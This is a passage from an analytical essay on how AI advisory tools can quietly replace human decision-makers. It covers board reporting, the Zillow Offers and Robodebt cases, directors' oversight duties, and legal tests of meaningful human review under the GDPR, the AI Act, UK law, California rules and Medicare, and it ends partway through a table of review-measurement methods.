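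All four premises have counterparts here. A company that gives more decisions to AI may be acting sensibly, because rivals that keep strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive. No such company is deciding how much influence humanity should have. Governments, investors and consumers also make changes for their own reasons. Economic growth may look like proof that all is well, as a low override rate does to the claims manager, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide people's loss of influence over what the economy produces. They also describe politicians who, like the reviewer who signs without reading, still pass the laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

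Competition plays a larger part in this version. An insurer's board could restore eight-minute checks if it were willing to pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to lose out to those who don't, so everyone might see the problem and still be unable to stop alone. They also doubt that one part of society would rescue another, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. All this is a forecast, which the example of a claims desk can illustrate but not prove.

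In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the forecast's feedback loops only ever make things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

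Events at the insurers partly support both sides. The lawsuits, press investigations and Senate inquiry are the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind, but they came slowly. Cigna was already adding tests to PxDx nine years before reporters described how its doctors used it.

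## What boards see and why they may learn late

The insurer's board could restore proper checks if it knew they had stopped. The reviewers know first, because they remember which files they opened. A manager, an executive and a committee usually sit between the reviewers and the board, and each shortens what they receive before passing it on.

### From the claims desk to the boardroom

The table shows what information people at each level might receive about the ten reviewers, who together sign 3,000 files a day and have 72 seconds for each one.

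| Who | What they receive | What they no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The files, the recommendations and a queue | |
| Team manager | Claims closed per hour, backlog, agreement rate | Which files anyone opened |
| Claims executive | Cost per claim, days to settle, number of complaints | The agreement rate, and differences between reviewers |
| Risk committee | One page per system, with a red, amber or green rating | The figures behind the rating, and any doubts among staff |
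| Board | A paragraph on cost, speed and complaints, and a statement that a person reviews every claim | What "reviews" means |

A board may learn late even if nobody lies to it. An executive can't read 3,000 files a day, and a board that received every team's figures would learn very little from them.

The statement "a person reviews every claim" is short enough to reach the board unchanged. The reviewers understand it to mean that they sign every claim, while a director will probably assume that someone considers the evidence. The wording fits both readings, so nobody who passes it on has an obvious reason to correct it.

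Complaints can mislead the board too. These reviewers miss about 77 of the tool's mistakes each day. If half of these are wrong refusals and one in ten of the claimants wrongly refused complains, that adds about four complaints a day. Suppose faster handling also cuts complaints about delay from 30 a day to 20. The board then sees total complaints fall by a fifth, from 30 a day to 24, in the same year that the checks stopped working.

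Real review costs more than nominal review. Spending eight minutes on each of 3,000 claim files would take 67 reviewers, so a director who saw the number of reviewers next to the number of claims could work out that there were too few. But the two figures may well be in different papers, and a small wage bill looks like the saving that the tool's business case promised. The board's figures therefore look better when the review isn't real, and a director would have to question an apparent saving to notice the problem.

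Staff can send warnings up the same route. If people at each of the four steps from reviewer to board pass on half the warnings they receive, only one in 16 reaches the board. Twenty warnings would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one through if each were judged independently. But an executive who dismisses the first will probably dismiss the rest.

This kind of filtering can happen in Aghion and Tirole's model because the subordinate chooses which findings to pass on. They show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's may communicate less when the superior has the right to decide, for fear of what the superior would do with the information. An executive whose bonus depends on cost per claim might not tell the board how many minutes are spent on each file, since the board could respond by hiring 57 more reviewers. If subordinate and superior want much the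 same thing, the superior's authority can encourage communication instead.

Aghion and Tirole point out that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Suppose a director receives 300 pages on Friday for a Tuesday meeting, and the paragraph about claims is on page 180. That director is in much the same position as a reviewer who has 72 seconds and a half-page summary.

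### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018, which bought, renovated and resold houses. It closed in November 2021 after heavy losses. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed an inability to predict house prices, but investors who sued the company blamed managers who had overridden the pricing system.

According to the investors' allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a pricing expert at first adjusted Zillow's automated estimate of a home's value and sent in a recommendation. Computer models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began using the automated estimate as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert.

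That spring, Zillow was behind its target for buying houses and started a catch-up plan, Project Ketchup. In the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), the lead investor, Jeremy Jaeger, alleges that Zillow programmed its system to add money to the price the algorithm and analysts reached. One former analyst said he could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet, but not the added amount. He remembered valuing a house at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. By his account, the additions affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. Another former employee estimated that they raised offers by 7–8% on average.

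If this is right, the analysts lost real authority over prices when managers who had the power to change the prices chose to do it. Zillow Offers would then not be a case of silent delegation. The tool may have played a part, though. The first analyst believed the additions reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but he couldn't say exactly why he thought so. No trial has tested any of these accounts.

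Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Better pricing could have produced that growth, and so could paying too much. On 5 August the company told investors that progress with its pricing models had driven the increase, according to Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), which the investors' lawyers filed at the Supreme Court. One stock analyst concluded that the updates "seem to be working". An outsider or a director who saw only the totals would have had little chance of telling which explanation was right.

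The profit figures were also misleading. Zillow aimed to keep its average gain or loss per home within 2%, and in the second quarter it gained nearly 5.8%. Zillow had probably bought many of the homes it sold that quarter before the largest additions, and prices had risen since. Its best results therefore came while it was buying the houses that would lose money. Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, so it could take about that long to learn that it had offered too much.

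Zillow Group wrote down its stock of houses by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 and expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, puts the number of homes for which Zillow had overpaid at nearly 18,000, so the write-down and further expected losses together come to roughly $30,000 a home. For the full year, Zillow Group reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million in its business of buying and selling houses.

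The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow's board decided on the morning of 2 November to close the business, and Zillow announced the closure the same day. The board may have known of the problem for some time before that. Zillow had stopped making new offers two weeks earlier, and the investors later alleged that it was already planning to shut the business down.

Barton and Zillow's president, Lloyd Frink, were both directors. A former employee told the investors' lawyers that he would be very surprised if Barton hadn't known about the additions. If Barton did know, at least one director was informed early, but it would still be unclear what the other eight heard.

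The lawsuits against the directors don't show what was in the board's papers. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow's Legal Battles Pile Up as Shareholder Suits Reach Federal Court* (2022) reported four by March 2022. In a further *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2022) that July, shareholder Michael Blake Randolph alleged that the directors had failed to maintain adequate controls. He argued that their positions gave them access to the facts, but the sources his lawyers named were company filings, news reports and other public material.

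A trial of the investors' case, set for September 2027, might have made those papers public. But in October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, outsiders may never learn when the rest of the board found out.

The evidence is better on what happened to warnings lower down in the company. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that staff had complained about overpaying, both in meetings and on the company's chat system. Managers mostly did nothing or replied that the model was working as intended.

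### Robodebt, where the government chose automation

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that leaders can openly choose automation and still not be told the most important fact about it. From 2015 the government used tax records to find welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. The software divided a person's yearly earnings equally across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

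Averaging income goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads their earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seem to have hidden A$13,000 while unemployed. If they couldn't produce old payslips, the government could demand money they didn't owe.

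The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. Yet the proposal given to Cabinet ministers in 2015 stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had seen advice that a change in the law was needed and had not asked why that advice had disappeared. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

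Cabinet knew that software would take over work that staff had done, and approved it partly for the expected savings. Ministers were missing only a few sentences of legal advice, and because that advice was on paper, investigators could trace it upward and find out who had stopped it. At the insurer, nobody writes a memo saying that reviewers no longer read the files, so there may be no document for an executive to withhold or an investigator to find.

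### What the law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors, beginning with a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court set out two ways to break the duty. Directors can fail completely to set up a system for reporting and control, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

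Most claims fail early. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue before suing themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Loses Bid to End Investors' Derivative Suit on CFPB Probe* explains that they can skip this step if most of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. In that earlier dispute, over a marketing programme, Zillow had eight directors, and the shareholders succeeded in raising reasonable doubt about at least four, as required. *Sciabacucchi v. Barton* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2020) explains that they had to do this with specific facts about the directors. Outsiders seldom have such facts. Zillow is a Washington company, but the court borrowed this test from *Stone v. Ritter*.

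Blue Bell, the ice-cream maker in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders used a right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records, and found no board committee on food safety and no regular discussion of it in the minutes. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the board. Blue Bell pointed out that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case continue, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had no system of its own for hearing about it.

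In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery used similar reasoning about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft had killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. A later suit concerned a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, and the directors won dismissal in 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. By then Boeing had a board committee on aerospace safety, which makes it harder to argue that the directors had no oversight system. Claims against directors still survive sometimes. The Court of Chancery let one proceed over workplace sexual misconduct, though it refused to extend the duty of oversight to the company's controlling shareholders.

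Lawyers at the firm Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* in mid-2026 that no Delaware court had reached a final decision on whether directors breached this duty by failing to oversee AI. They think the older cases show what a court would look for.

Those cases suggest that the insurer's directors would be fairly safe from liability. Blue Bell's board received no regular reports on food safety, but the insurer's board gets a page on the claims tool every quarter. A shareholder could argue that the page leaves out the one thing that matters, but even a poor reporting system is usually enough to defeat a claim that there was none. The other kind of claim requires showing that directors ignored warnings, which is hard to do if managers kept those warnings from them.

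The directors' liability would depend largely on whether any law required a person to decide the claims. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors to account for breaches of the law than for bad business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. The insurer's directors can call a tool's expensive mistakes a business risk, but they have a weaker defence if the law requires human review and the insurer doesn't provide it.

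### Is it the board's business?

A director might reply that the board doesn't need to know who settles each claim. Boards meet a few times a year, and it is managers' job to decide how staff and software divide the work. If the tool pays the right claims quickly and cheaply, a director who asks how many seconds each reviewer spends is interfering. Every extra page in the board's papers also takes attention from the rest, so a board that asks for everything will end up as overloaded as the claims desk.

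This is a good argument about individual claims, and probably about small claims as a group, but it is less persuasive when the tool takes over nearly all claims. At 3,000 a day, the insurer handles about 750,000 claims in a working year. If an executive had proposed removing the reviewers and letting software settle all 750,000, the board would surely have expected to discuss it. The result is much the same if the reviewers stay but stop reading the claims, so that change deserves the same discussion.

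The board may also be vouching for the review. If the insurer tells customers and regulators that a person considers every claim, the directors are responsible for a company that makes a false statement 750,000 times a year. They could reasonably leave the claims to managers and still want to know whether that statement is true. On this view, a board needs to know which kinds of decision the company says people make, and whether people actually make them. A committee could do most of the checking.

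### What directors tell pollsters

In 2026, Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs about how their boards work. Their companies had turnovers above £50 million and were in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI puts Board decision-making under pressure* (2026), 86% of directors said that rigid or inconsistent decision-making had contributed to delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the past six months. Boards expected AI to reshape their companies, but 40% of respondents thought that boards themselves would change little or not at all over the next five years.

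Board Intelligence sells technology and advice to boards, so it benefits if boards seem to need help. The reported results cover how boards decide, not what managers tell them about AI. They are consistent with directors often being short of time, but can't show how many directors are mistaken about human review.

Even a better questionnaire couldn't get directors to report what they don't know. A director who believes that staff review every claim will say so, whether or not they do. Asking whether AI is on the board's agenda wouldn't help much either, since the insurer's board discusses its tool every quarter. Researchers would have to compare answers from directors and reviewers at the same companies.

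### Do boards often learn late?

Boards nearly always learn later than reviewers, as they do about almost everything in a company. The more serious claim is that they often learn too late to prevent most of the harm.

The known cases can't show how often boards learn too late. Journalists and courts look into companies where something has gone badly wrong, and a board that found the problem early and fixed it has no reason to publicise it. The table compares two hypothetical worlds, each with 100 companies where an advisory tool has quietly taken over decisions. In both, only the companies whose boards don't find out in time end up in the news.

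| | Most boards find out early | No board finds out early |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds out early and corrects it | 80 | 0 |
| Board finds out late or never | 20 | 100 |
| Companies that fail in public | 10 | 10 |
| Public failures where the board didn't find out in time | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

Boards usually learn late in only one of the two worlds. Newspaper readers would see the same ten failures in both, so in either world they might reasonably conclude that boards usually learn late. The table also includes companies whose boards never find out because nothing visibly goes wrong. These companies could outnumber all the others, especially where wrong refusals leave no trace.

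The real cases are less clear than the hypothetical ones, and none is a clear example of a board that believed people were deciding and discovered too late that a tool was. At Zillow, managers had chosen the policy, and it is not publicly known when most of the directors found out. Robodebt had a cabinet instead of a company board, and ministers had approved the automation. At Cigna and naviHealth, the reporting and court records are mostly about staff, managers and executives.

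There is good reason to expect that some boards learn late that an advisory tool has become the real decision-maker, because each level of management removes information the board would need, and the figures that remain tend to improve as checking declines. This supports the claim that boards may learn late, but showing that they often do would require a count. A fair count would start with companies not chosen for their failures, such as every insurer a regulator examines in a given year, and compare what each board read with what the company's reviewers were doing at the time.

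## Legal tests of whether a person decided

An insurer's directors have a weaker defence for its mistakes if the law required a person to make the decisions. Courts, legislators and regulators have written several tests of whether a person did. Suppose a reviewer on the claims desk has the whole file on screen and a working "pay" button, but only 72 seconds for a burst-pipe claim that takes eight minutes to check properly. If the tool recommends refusing the claim and the reviewer signs the refusal, who counts as having decided depends on which test is applied.

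### A credit score that was already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

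The article doesn't mention the reviewer's information, time or authority. Read literally, "solely" would mean that the rule didn't cover a refusal a person had merely signed. Regulators rejected that reading early. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises British and European guidance that required reviewers to actively check and weigh the recommendation and to consider all the available input data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that they were not to apply recommendations "routinely". A reviewer with less than a sixth of the time a proper check takes can hardly have considered all the data.

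The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, looked at the score instead of the reviewer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

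On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision, because the score played "a determining role" in whether the applicant got credit. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The rule applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges didn't ask what the bank's staff knew, how long they had or whether they could overrule the score.

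The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision and so would not owe OQ an explanation of its scoring. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

This is the legal test closest to the counterfactual test, since both depend on how far the machine's output determines the outcome. But a high refusal rate, like a high agreement rate, is weak evidence that the output determines the outcome. The judgment doesn't define "strongly" or give a method for distinguishing a bank whose staff never look beyond the score from one whose staff examine each applicant's finances and usually reach the same answer.

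At 72 seconds per claim, the insurer's reviewers can properly check at most 15% of the files, so a court could well find that refusals draw strongly on the tool. It is less clear whether the judgment applies to a tool the insurer built itself, because the argument about gaps concerned three parties. An insurer that owns the tool can find out how it works and explain the refusal. If a vendor supplies the tool and keeps its workings secret, the claimant is in much the same position as OQ.

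If the refusal counts as automated, the insurer might argue that its contract with the customer makes automation necessary. The claimant could then ask for human intervention, but the new reviewer might also have only 72 seconds and could repeat the first one's mistake, as a second doctor did at Cigna.

### Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on disputes involving drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said staff in a specialist risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

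The appeal court found that the involvement of Uber's staff amounted to little more than a symbolic act, so the decisions were automated. Uber had sent the drivers standard messages and hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it produced scores such as the estimated probability that a driver was committing fraud.

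The court's questions about qualifications are about information, because a reviewer can't use evidence they don't understand. The court set no minimum time for a review. But Uber lost because it couldn't show what its staff had contributed, and the insurer would have the same difficulty, because its records contain only a recommendation, a signature 72 seconds later and a standard letter.

### A duty to make oversight possible

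Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand and override the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, particularly when the system gives recommendations to a person who decides. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

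Together, the two articles cover information and authority. They address time only by implication, since effective oversight takes time and "support" could include a reasonable caseload. The provision on automation bias is fairly weak because it requires a design that helps people stay aware of the bias but doesn't require evidence that they resist it.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a different kind of involvement from Article 22. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires someone on the loop who is prepared and able to step in. The insurer's reviewer might have to do both, signing each claim and noticing when the signing has become automatic. Baum and Laux say designers have to plan for this double role.

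The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so Article 14 would not cover a tool that recommends refusing a claim for a burst pipe, even once the rules apply.

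### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that particular cases do or don't qualify. This part of the Act came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

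The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), which regulates data protection in the UK, consulted on draft guidance about the new rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The draft chapter on scope, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
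- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data behind the decision.

Three of the ICO's five criteria concern authority or influence, and the other two concern information. Time per case isn't on the list, which the ICO describes as non-exhaustive. But the reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision, and 72 seconds isn't enough to take account of a forty-page file. The draft also rules out relying on spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

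If the ten reviewers on the claims desk properly check the 423 claims a day that they have time for and sign the rest unread, then by the ICO's criteria the insurer makes 423 human decisions and 2,577 automated ones a day, although a reviewer signs every form. If they instead spend 72 seconds on each claim, all 3,000 decisions are probably automated, even though the reviewers are working just as hard.

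UK law doesn't forbid most automated decisions, so an insurer could openly let its tool settle small claims. It would have to tell claimants about the automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The ICO lists the provision or denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, so a refused claim could easily count as significant. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

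This gives British companies less reason than an outright ban would to pretend that a person decides, but they can still avoid the safeguards by calling a tool "decision support". Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many of the employers had described their tools as supporting human decision-makers.

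The ICO doesn't seem to have applied that lesson consistently. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's impact, notes that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. The recruitment findings suggest that such labels are poor evidence of what people do. In a government survey the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but the insurer could sincerely have given both answers.

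Under its draft guidance, the ICO doesn't treat software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A British insurer with a list like Cigna's PxDx might also argue, on this basis, that its managers made the decision when they wrote the list. The draft isn't final law, but it will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

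Britain's intelligence services have a much easier test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The reviewer with 72 seconds clearly has that opportunity, and a doctor with 1.2 seconds arguably would too.

### California and the missing word "time"

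California's rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a "significant decision". According to the law firm Kegler Brown, human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the technology has substantially replaced the person, and the business must notify people, let them opt out and explain the technology on request, subject to some exceptions.

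The definition covers information and authority, but several commenters proposed that a reviewer should have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". They warned that automation bias would grow as AI became standard at work. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused to add time, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to public comments, that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources".

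On that interpretation, the reviewer with 72 seconds isn't involved enough, because the analysis needs eight minutes. But the commitment is in a reply to a comment and not in the rule, so a business that reads only the rule might think a trained reviewer with authority is enough.

Businesses complained to the California Privacy Protection Agency that a reviewer might find it impossible to consider everything "relevant". The agency kept the word but replied that a reviewer doesn't have to analyse "all" information. The plumber's report is plainly relevant to the burst-pipe claim, but in a less obvious case an insurer could use this reply to argue that its reviewer had looked at enough of the file.

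The California Privacy Protection Agency also narrowed the rules while drafting them. An earlier version applied to technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which would have covered many advisory tools no matter who signed off on the decision. Commenters objected that companies had avoided a New York City law on hiring software by adding minimal human involvement, and would do the same in California. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* shows that the agency also removed language on evaluating the need for human involvement from the required risk assessments, along with a requirement concerning the company's board.

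Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* lists the areas covered as finance and lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* describes the financial category as services such as loans, payments and bank accounts. A refused home-insurance claim doesn't appear to fall into any of these areas, so the Californian test probably wouldn't apply to this reviewer.

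### Medicare's rule about the individual patient

Since January 2024, US Medicare rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical need on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

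In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, explained how this rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end payment based on that prediction alone. It breaks the rule if it uses a tool that bases the decision on data about other patients instead of the patient's own records. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege a very similar practice.

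The Medicare rule is strong on information, because it specifies the evidence the decision must rest on. It also requires expertise but sets no minimum review time. If a similar rule covered home insurance, the reviewer would have to base a refusal on the evidence about the claimant's own pipe and the plumber's report. A reviewer who relied only on the tool's general estimate that such stains usually come from slow leaks would break the rule. A breach could be hard to prove, though, because the word "alone" leaves a loophole much like the one left by "solely". The insurer could add a sentence from the file to each refusal and argue that the prediction was only one reason among several.

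### One reviewer under each test

The table shows how each test applies to the reviewer who has the file and the authority but only 72 seconds. It leaves out limits on scope, which would exempt the home insurer from several of the rules.

| Test | Conditions it covers | Did the reviewer decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | None expressly | Yes, because a person signed |
| SCHUFA judgment | None; it looks at the score's influence | Probably not, if refusals nearly always follow the tool |
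| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Mainly information | Probably not, unless the insurer can show a real contribution |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Information and authority; time by implication | Doubtful, because the oversight must be effective |
| UK Act with the ICO's draft guidance | Information and authority; time by implication | No, for any claim that needs the full eight minutes |
| UK test for intelligence services | Authority, or at least some influence | Yes |
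| California | Information and authority; time according to the agency | Probably not |
| Medicare | Information and expertise | Not if the refusal rests only on the tool's prediction |

The reviewer passes tests that require only the power to say no, but usually fails those that also require using the evidence. None of the rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. This is understandable because cases differ so much, but it leaves each organisation to judge whether its reviewers have enough time.

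The results would differ for a well-trained but deferential reviewer. Suppose the insurer allows twelve minutes, and the reviewer looks through the whole file and adopts the tool's answer, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly did. This reviewer would probably satisfy the British and Californian definitions, because they looked at the relevant data and could have changed the result. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the tool's recommendation might still count as the real decision. Legal tests that list what reviewers need can therefore miss deference. Measuring the tool's influence can catch it, but may also penalise reasonable trust in a good tool.

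### Do these rules make bad tools respectable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve this.

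A government that wants to use a contested algorithm can answer critics by promising that a person will check every result. If the person can't do that job, the algorithm causes the same harm as it would without the check, but the promise makes it easier to adopt and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

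The heart-sound experiment supports Green's premise, since people with time and full authority still often followed an AI that had stopped working. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are evidence against applying that premise everywhere, because they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Green's proposal allows for both results, because Allegheny could have presented its evidence and kept using its tool, while an agency whose only evidence was a signed form would have had to stop.

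Crootof and colleagues cite Green's survey and share much of his diagnosis. Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks judgement or compassion, so they add a person who has them. But combining a person and a machine creates new problems, such as automation bias, that neither has alone, and a rule that simply adds a reviewer doesn't address them. Crootof and colleagues call this error the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

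Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system of people and machines. They argue that lawmakers should first decide what the person is there to do, then set rules for the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They draw on railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have long had to consider how operators and equipment work together. They use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. On the claims desk, their approach might mean rules about caseloads, staff training, how the screen presents the evidence, and what happens to an override after the reviewer files it.

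This meets part of Green's objection. A caseload limit would help the reviewer with 72 seconds, while another sentence about "meaningful" involvement wouldn't. But it doesn't show that the redesigned system will work, so a regulator would still need the kind of evidence Green wants. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision, and discuss alternatives to having a person in the loop. Green puts more of the burden on whoever wants to use the algorithm. For a tool that is already running, the two approaches could lead to similar inspections.

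### The problem of proof

Even a well-written test requires someone to establish what happened when the reviewer signed, and the claimant is badly placed to do so. Under the GDPR, a person's right to an account of the logic behind a decision depends on the decision being automated. The claimant may therefore have to show that the refusal was automated before getting the information needed to show it.

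The law offsets this in two ways. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and Uber lost partly because it couldn't. The CJEU also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it, so a regulator can investigate without waiting for a claimant to work out what happened.

It is easier to prove a pattern than what happened on one claim. A regulator who knows that ten reviewers signed 3,000 claims in 60 working hours can show that most didn't get eight minutes. But those figures don't show whether a particular reviewer opened the plumber's report on a particular claim. The SCHUFA test suits evidence about patterns, because the referring court relied on what happens in almost all cases. The ICO's criteria apply to each decision, so they fit an individual complaint better but are much harder to check.

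The ICO recommends keeping a record of how the person was involved in each decision. A tick-box that reads "I have considered the file" would create such a record, but it would prove almost nothing because a reviewer can tick it without opening the file. A written reason is better evidence, but the tool may have supplied it, as it did for many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial. Writing a reason also takes time, and if it takes 20 seconds, the reviewer has 52 seconds left to read the file.

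## Finding and correcting silent delegation

To find out whether its reviewers still decide claims, an insurer has to measure what they do, not just ask them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Claims reviewers could likewise believe they are deciding claims when they aren't.

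### Six ways to measure review

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time logs | Approvals too fast for a proper check | Reviewers who take their time and defer anyway | Leaving files open over lunch |
| Override rates by reviewer | Reviewers who change nothing although the tool makes mistakes | Whether the overrides are right | Overriding a few claims at random |
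| Later outcomes of overrides | Whether reviewers improve on the tool when they disagree | Mistakes they agreed with, and refusals nobody contests | Overriding only the safest claims |
| Blind second review of agreed claims | Mistakes that reviewers let through | Mistakes that both people make | Choosing easy claims to audit |
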